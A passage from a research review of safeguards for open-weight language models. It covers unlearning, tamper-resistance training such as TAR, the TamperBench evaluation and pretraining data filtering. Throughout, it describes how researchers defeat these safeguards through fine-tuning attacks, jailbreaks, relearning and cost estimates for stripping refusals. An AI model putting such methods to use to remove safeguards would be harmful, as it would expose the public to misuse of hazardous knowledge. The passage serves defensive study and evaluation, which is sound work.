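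They also trained a third model, with random initial weights, to imitate the ideal one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model did. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues realised it could also make unlearning last longer. A developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit the knowledge hidden in the old weights.

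The copy reproduces the faults of the unlearning, so the unlearning still has to be done well. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model scored 62% after RMU on the problems it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to forget. With another method, it scored 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the copy made with the other method, but it was still a clear improvement on RMU alone.

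Training a fresh model takes far more computing than ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise, then repairs it by distillation. More damage makes the removal more durable but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO removed knowledge about as durably as training a new model on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computing. The developer would also need to label only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

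The evidence is weaker for realistic hazards. On WMDP, UNDO made a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, more resistant to relearning, but its general-knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model. A large developer could do more repair, and unlearning first would add little expense if it already planned to distil its model.

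### More precise unlearning in 2026

Newer methods do less damage to neighbouring knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) introduced one called PINT. A model can recite a sentence only if its activations carry information about which token comes next. PINT trains the model to weaken the statistical link between its activations and the next token in the text it should forget, but doesn't push all the activations towards one point as RMU does.

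Shkabrii and colleagues tested the difference on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university subject. They tried to remove the occupations of 256 of these people from the models while keeping their university subjects. Both methods reduced accuracy on the occupations nearly to chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the university subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT left it at 97%. PINT also worked on Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than those in the RMU paper. It lowered the model's score on the WMDP computer-security questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and its general-knowledge score by only 0.2 points.

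It is less certain that PINT removes knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many forgotten tokens a model can predict beyond guessing. The limit depends on the strength of the statistical link, but it applies only to the model before any retraining, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also predicted Korean badly until someone retrained it. Linear probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens after PINT than after any rival method. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Deeb and Roger point out that probes also found little in RMU models that people later jailbroke.

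The best evidence for PINT comes from random noise that the researchers planted in a model's training examples. After PINT, a statistical test could no longer detect any trace of the noise, and the model kept 91% of its usefulness, compared with 63% for the best rival method at the same level of forgetting. But random noise is unrelated to anything else a model has learned, so it should be easier to remove cleanly than virology. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that passing current tests "does not prove that the information can never be recovered", and recommend combining unlearning with careful data selection and access controls.

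### Knowledge that overlaps or can be rebuilt

Even if a method removed exactly what its developer chose, choosing what to remove would still be hard, because some knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker, for example, both need to know how viruses infect cells. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), by Fazl Barez and colleagues, raises this objection and gives the example of computer security, in which attack and defence depend on closely intertwined skills. Casper and colleagues repeat that example.

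The overlap varies by subject. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law, and its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed basic economics instead, its score on econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. They think biology contains some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, that a developer could remove without much harm to medicine. They are less hopeful about computer security, and for such subjects they suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved specialists the original, much as OpenAI and Anthropic later gave vetted security professionals access to more capable or less restricted models.

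A capable model may also be able to deduce the knowledge that unlearning removed. It can't deduce an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, but much of science follows from principles that a useful model has to keep. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful. This objection becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning, and Deeb and Roger's test does not address it because the test covers only facts that nobody could guess.

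Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. A model that has unlearned a research paper can still process it if someone includes it in a request, and many models can now search the web. Only the supplier of a hosted model can screen for this.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs. Doing one does not guarantee the other, because a model can lose every training example about a subject and still produce similar text by generalising from the rest, while an output filter can block the text without changing the weights. They conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what AI models do. Like filtering, it restricts the topics a model can cover but not the purposes people use it for.

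### Whether added cost is enough

Defenders of unlearning can reply that it doesn't need to be perfect. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach, even if some of it remains in the weights. Casper and colleagues similarly write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard on an open-weight model, so a practical safeguard can only aim to make this sufficiently difficult.

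This reply is fairly convincing for hosted models. Their users can't freely retrain the weights, so even knowledge that unlearning has hidden rather than removed is harder to extract, and unlearning gives some protection if a filter fails.

The case for unlearning is less convincing for open-weight models, because recovering the removed knowledge has often taken little extra work. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the hidden knowledge by retraining a model on 628 questions, which takes very little computing compared with the original training. As with the floppy disks, only one person has to succeed, because that person can share the retrained model with others.

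Distillation makes removed knowledge even harder to recover, because anyone who wants it back has to teach it to the model almost from the beginning. Other researchers have tried to make retraining harder, with methods such as TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), or have trained models that never saw the material. None of these methods can stop a determined owner who has the right texts and enough computing power, but collecting virology texts and teaching them to a model takes much more work than uncovering what the model already knows.

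## Training open-weight models to resist tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove a safeguard or restore an ability. Unlearning alone gives little protection against it, so researchers have begun attacking their own models during training so that the safeguards might survive later attacks by others. The best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), resisted tampering far better than ordinary unlearning in its developers' tests. Independent researchers then defeated it using much the same tests, and found that the protected model could barely do school mathematics.

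### Why downloaded weights are the hardest to protect

Open-weight models "come with no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. Developers also can't filter or monitor the requests people send to these models.

A developer can still forbid certain uses in the licence, but has few ways to enforce the ban. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

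The owner can also retrain the model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, for example when a company trains it to answer questions about its products. Standard tests often miss the change.

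Customers can also tamper with a hosted model if its supplier sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than $0.20. But a supplier can inspect the customer's training data and test or repair the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. The developer of an open-weight model has to build all the protection into the weights before publishing them.

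### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for a limited number of steps, such as 500. Each step updates the weights once, based on a small batch of examples. They don't try to stop an attacker who could afford a large part of the model's original training, because such an attacker could train a new model without safeguards.

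TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this is an unlearning method similar to RMU. The second stage repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Simulate several attacks on the model, each consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works after each attack.
3. Adjust the original, unattacked weights so that the safeguard would have survived better, while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

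The training searches for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*<sub>TR</sub> × average of *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- attack(*θ*) is the set of weights that results from a simulated attack on *θ*, and the average is over the simulated attacks.
- *L*<sub>TR</sub> is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still works on hazardous text.
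- *L*<sub>retain</sub> is the retain loss, which is low if the model still handles ordinary text well. It adds the model's errors in predicting that text to the squared distance its activations have moved since the first stage.
- *λ*<sub>TR</sub> and *λ*<sub>retain</sub> set the relative importance of the two losses. For biology and computer security, they were 4 and 1.

TAR differs from RMU mainly in the first term. RMU's forget loss is low if the model's current activations on hazardous text are scrambled, whereas TAR's is low only if the safeguard still works after someone retrains the model.

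In principle, each adjustment requires calculating how a small change in the original weights would alter the outcome of a 64-step attack, which takes a great deal of computation. As a shortcut, TAR calculates which change would improve the attacked weights and applies the same change to the original ones.

The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> turned out to matter a great deal. An earlier method had tried to make the attacker's training errors as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead tried to keep the model uncertain about the next token, as measured by its entropy:

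entropy = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives to each possible token. Suppose there were only four. A model that gave each a probability of 25% would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum, and would only be guessing. A model that gave one token 97% and the others 1% each would have an entropy of about 0.24 bits. With entropy as the target, the resistance eventually lasted through all 64 steps of the simulated attacks.

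### The developers' results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, separately for each of three hazardous subjects. They then tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks and the other two against 24 each, including many kinds that the model had not met in training. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%:

| Subject | Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack (average) |
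|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Computer security | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Computer security | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

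RMU's protection almost disappeared after an attack, while most of TAR's remained. But TAR reduced the model's general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with about 1 for RMU.

The averages also make TAR look safer than it was. In biology, six of the 26 attacks brought accuracy back above 50%, and one reached 68%, nearly the score of the unprotected model. An owner who can try several attacks needs only one to work, so the most successful attack matters more than the average. TAR did better by this standard in chemistry and computer security, where no attack raised accuracy above 38%.

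TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training. Even before tampering, TAR lowered the quality of the model's conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the paper. Its abstract described safeguards that attackers could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and some of the test attacks ran for 5,000 steps. The published abstract has "hundreds" instead of "thousands", and the usual length of a test attack fell from 1,000 steps to 500. The shorter attacks were, if anything, more effective, since the attacked RMU model's average biology score rose from 57.7% to 64.9% between versions. In the published paper, they thank five researchers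 who had tested TAR, whose findings probably contributed to the change.

### Repeating the tests

Those five belonged to a team from Princeton and Google. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined TAR and a similar method, Representation Noising (RepNoise), which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that each method's developers claimed it could resist.

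They first reran the original tests five times each, with some random variation between runs. The RepNoise developers had not varied their runs. In two of the three RepNoise tests, the most successful attack run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's developers had reported that two of three biology attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%.

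The developers' figures were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so nobody had reported false results. But a single run is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try again. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) and an 89% chance in ten.

Other small changes in testing affected how well the defences appeared to work. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues changed the training settings slightly or used standard training software instead of the developers' own. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the usual biology test, but more than 45% when they changed the format of the questions and graded its full written answers. Nobody had tampered with this model, so it had kept more hazardous knowledge than the usual test showed.

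TAR's developers had meanwhile found a mistake in that model's training. The text meant to preserve its ordinary abilities contained a lot of biology. They released a corrected model, whose score no longer rose with the new question format, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues also gave it a wider range of tests than the developers had used:

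| Test | Before TAR | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The developers had measured ordinary ability with the general-knowledge test, which shows the smallest relative loss, probably because a multiple-choice answer requires only one letter, whereas a mathematics answer requires several coherent sentences. The last two rows also show that using TAR to make the model forget hazardous biology made it more willing to answer other harmful requests.

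Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases, but they want developers to make narrower claims. They suggest the ratings for household safes as an example to follow. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, and buyers can plan accordingly.

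### TamperBench

Teams that propose defences tend to choose their own attacks and measurements, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) developed *TamperBench* to test many models in the same way. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, which were mostly malicious but included fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10%.

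The 10% limit excludes models that comply with any request but have lost much of their knowledge. Without the limit, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cut its general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may look dangerous in a refusal test but be of little use to a criminal.

Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences. The most effective of these defences, TAR, lowered the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack the model with TAR scored 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's knowledge and reduced the harmfulness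 score after accidental tampering from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average score after malicious tampering.

The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none of the resulting models withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful. They also tried a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. These conditions roughly match those of a business that fine-tunes a model on customer messages, a few of which are abusive. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack raised the harmfulness of every protected model to at least 0.82.

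Most of these models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer. Preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. *TamperBench* tested only whether models keep refusing. In its developers' results, TAR was weaker at this than at its other use. *TamperBench* did not test models that had never learned the hazardous material.

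*TamperBench* named a method called Triplet as the leading defence in an earlier abstract, published on the website of the research group FAR.AI. The version for a conference in August 2026 doesn't mention Triplet in its abstract, and concludes that current defences "largely fail".

### Newer defences

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) builds on TAR's central idea by scaling up the attacks that a model faces in training. Casper and colleagues suggest making the simulated attacks more varied, because each team has so far used only a narrow class of them. They also suggest running this kind of training for much longer, or during the model's original training. But they concede that methods applied after the original training may not be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

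Another defence, proposed in *Fool's Gold* (2026), is to deceive people who remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which a developer teaches the model false information about hazardous procedures so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. However, this can also make the model wrong about related subjects, and a student who asks an innocent question might get a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

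*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Booster with another older defence to protect models on fine-tuning services. After an attack on Llama-2-7B, the combination produced the least harmful content of the defences compared, but Booster alone had the highest refusal rate, at only 50% of test requests.

Better tests may help researchers recognise real improvements in tamper resistance. Most existing tests compare a model before and after an attack, so they can miss the difference between a safeguard that fails at fine-tuning step 50 and one that lasts until step 5,000. *TamperTest* measures the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score, the tamper resistance integral. Fine-tuning is only part of the threat. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may be able to defeat its safeguards without retraining it, and with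 far fewer resources.

### What several hundred steps cost

Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning at best. Defences that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

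Several hundred training steps cost very little. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion weights cost roughly $200, so 500 steps would cost about $10. The attacker also has to find suitable training text and know how to use it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the text is a serious obstacle, and attackers need less expertise as AI agents get better at this kind of engineering.

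The essay also calculates how strong a safeguard would have to be to last. Suppose a developer wants removing it to cost more than $10,000 for the next three years. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, removal must cost about $27,000 today (10,000 × 1.4<sup>3</sup>), more than 100 times the $200 in the estimate. Including better training methods raises the factor to about 4.2 a year and the required cost today to about $740,000. The second calculation may be too pessimistic, since a better way of training new models doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to retrain an old one.

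Large models might be harder to tamper with. The essay represents the cost of removal as

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> × (*N* / *N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost for a model with *N*<sub>0</sub> weights, *N* is the number of weights in the larger model, and *k* describes how quickly the cost grows with size. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, a model with 70 billion would cost $2,000 if *k* is 1 and $20,000 if *k* is 2. Reaching $27,000 would take a *k* of about 2.1. The essay's author knew of no published measurement of *k*. It could even be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and an attacker might therefore need fewer steps.

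No safeguard can raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, because the attacker would then do that instead. Training the largest models is still very expensive, so in theory safeguards could improve a lot.

### Whether a weak barrier is worth having

Supporters of tamper resistance can fairly say that it doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that it would help regulators and developers with the dual-use problem, and that a developer whose model is easy to turn to critical harm may be breaching its legal duty to take reasonable care. The Booster result suggests that even a few dozen steps of resistance can be valuable against careless owners, who don't intend an attack and so won't repeat one that fails.

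The argument is weaker for determined owners, because one person who pays the $10 can share the altered weights with everyone else.

Qi and colleagues worry that a weak safeguard could also do harm by giving developers and policymakers a false sense of security. The safeguard's effect depends largely on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer was going to publish the weights anyway, some resistance is better than none, as long as it doesn't ruin the model. But suppose the safeguard prevents a fifth of the misuse, and because of it a developer publishes a dangerous model that it would otherwise have kept on its servers. The remaining four-fifths of the misuse is then additional harm, minus any misuse that would have got past the hosted model's controls.

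Developers can reduce this risk by tampering with a model themselves and deciding whether to publish it based on what the altered version can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open up a model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows. The evidence from TAR and *TamperBench* makes it sensible for assessors to assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

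### Moving control from weights to hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting weights is the wrong approach. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors used for AI. Countries without these processors can still download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to unsupervised copies or foreign suppliers, and regulators will see less of what they do.

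Gomes would rather attach controls to the chips, since even a freely copied model has to run on something. One proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a chip and a special processor that checks compliance inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Hardware must keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing.
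- The most capable models may run only on approved, verified installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Hardware must regularly report that it complies, and loses some of its abilities if it fails to.

These rules would give governments a much better view of large training projects. They would take years to have their full effect because chips without the new controls will stay in use. The rules also depend on the cooperation of a few companies, such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Gomes acknowledges both problems. For machines without a network connection, he suggests licences that the hardware can check offline and the owner renews from time to time.

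The rules are less suited to the problem of tampering. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 500-step attack on a model with 8 billion weights would take about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations if it used 30,000 tokens a step. The European Commission's guideline for identifying a general-purpose model is 10<sup>23</sup>, more than 100,000 times as much. Gomes similarly criticizes European law, pointing out that the most dangerous modifications take so little computing that they fall below its thresholds. The first of his own rules would have the same gap unless the threshold were extremely low, and then it would also record a vast number of harmless student and business projects.

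The second rule, a form of hardware locking, could prevent tampering with the most capable models, but it would also make them much less open. If a model runs only on approved installations, a university can't download it and change it freely. The rule wouldn't cover the smaller models that Gomes wants poorer countries to have, many of which already run on home computers.

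## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training both start with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. Developers can instead remove hazardous documents before pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. The model then never learns from those documents, so a later owner has no hidden knowledge to recover. This method, called pretraining data filtering, has so far been the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. But it works much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others, and it can't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it later.

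### Filtering 400 million documents

The main public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch. All had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but the researchers filtered that text in different ways. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions. The filters targeted the subjects in the biology part of WMDP, the test that Li and colleagues used to evaluate RMU.

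Having a good language model read all 410 million web documents would cost a great deal, so the researchers filtered in two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had collected from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, which learned from about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

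The classifier processed only 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents used in the final stage of training. Building and running the whole system took 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model. The researchers also tried a cruder filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the keywords.

On a set of labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher in the real training data, where hazardous documents are rarer. With a much higher threshold, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents. If the true share of hazardous documents is close to that, about nine in ten documents that the keyword search removed were harmless.

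Such a rate would be intolerable in a drone or a hosted model, where each false alarm stops a user. In data filtering, each false alarm removes only one document, and the model can usually learn the same things from others. But most of the documents removed by mistake cover subjects close to the hazardous ones. The keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is abnormally small, so the filter also removes much ordinary medical writing.

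### What the filtered models had not learned

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Someone who always picked the longest answer on the WMDP biology test would score 46%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. Random guessing gives 25% on that version too.

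| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords only for web pages, both stages for the final text | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the model rated answers separately, filtering lowered its score to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the filters removed only 42% and 50% of the score above guessing. The average of four general tests fell by 0.5 points with the keyword filter and rose by 1.8 with the mixed one, so both filters did little visible harm to general performance.

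Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). A small language model scored every document for hazardous content, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above random guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The filter removed 2.9 of those points, or a third.

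Chen and colleagues also found that better test results don't guarantee a better filter. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was the best of their classifiers at sorting artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. A developer may discover such a mistake only after a long training run and, as Casper and colleagues point out, may then have to train the model again from scratch.

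### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Filtering's main advantage over unlearning is that it holds up better when someone retrains the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. Filtering also withstood accidental tampering. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit-Breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

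In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think getting the text would be harder than getting the computing power. Their own attack used 24,453 documents that specialists had already collected for research, and they suggest that assembling a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to find. But nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

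The researchers also tried to misinform the models, rather than just leave them ignorant, by adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

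### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering withholds hazardous knowledge from every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for approved users, but training a leading model is so expensive that few would want to do it twice. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have therefore tried to confine the knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

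Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of every layer for biology, roughly 2–3% of its units, in a model with 254 million weights. They then trained the model on Wikipedia as follows:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved part.
- For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.
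- The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology, trained the whole model in the usual way.
- After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Deleting the reserved part was about as hard to undo as filtering the training data. Fine-tuning raised performance on biology to an ordinary model's level after 50 steps if the researchers had used RMU, 350 if they had deleted the reserved part, and 325 to 350 if they had filtered the data. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, compared with about 137 million in the original training data, so an owner would have to teach the model the subject almost from the beginning. Confinement slowed training on general knowledge by about 5–6%.

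Confinement also works better than filtering when the labelling misses some documents. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. A filter would have let the model learn from all of them. With confinement, the model after the deletion was only as good at Spanish as if it had been trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too.

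Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Working at AE Studio with Anthropic, they trained a model with 800 million weights and four removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each version.

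They measured what remained after a deletion with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the deletion had no effect, and 0 means perfect removal. With complete labels, the modular model closely matched models trained on filtered data. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with the modular method.

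The ratio of 0.60 exaggerates how much knowledge remains, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from its general command of English, without knowing any virology. The measure is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging danger. The retraining test was also mild, using about 0.5 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

A supplier could use such modules to give approved customers a fuller version of a hosted model, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already vet security professionals. It could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

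### Why OpenAI's filter seemed to do little

The most important contrary evidence concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had filtered the model's training data for hazardous material, using a filter from the earlier GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend more than $1 million on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of their tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*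 (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of biological or cyber risk.

The filter does not seem to have had much effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology data. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have been noticeably worse at biology than o4-mini, but the two models did about equally well.

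This conflicts less with *Deep Ignorance* than it first appears, because removing half the documents on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of them. Suppose that 20 documents explain the same fact. If each has a 50% chance of being removed, about ten will remain, and a model trained on ten explanations of a fact is likely to learn it. The chance that none remain is about one in a million. A filter with an independent 98% chance of catching each document removes all 20 about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

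The comparisons also differ in quality. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed mainly in their data. OpenAI compared two separate products, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of the filter. The tests differed too, since WMDP mostly tests recall of facts, while OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which depends more on reasoning.

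Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI has not published how much its filter removed. Casper and colleagues complain that model documentation often leaves out such details. O'Brien and Casper wrote both that paper and *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not neutral, but the complaint is fair. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, another *Deep Ignorance* researcher, called the large AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

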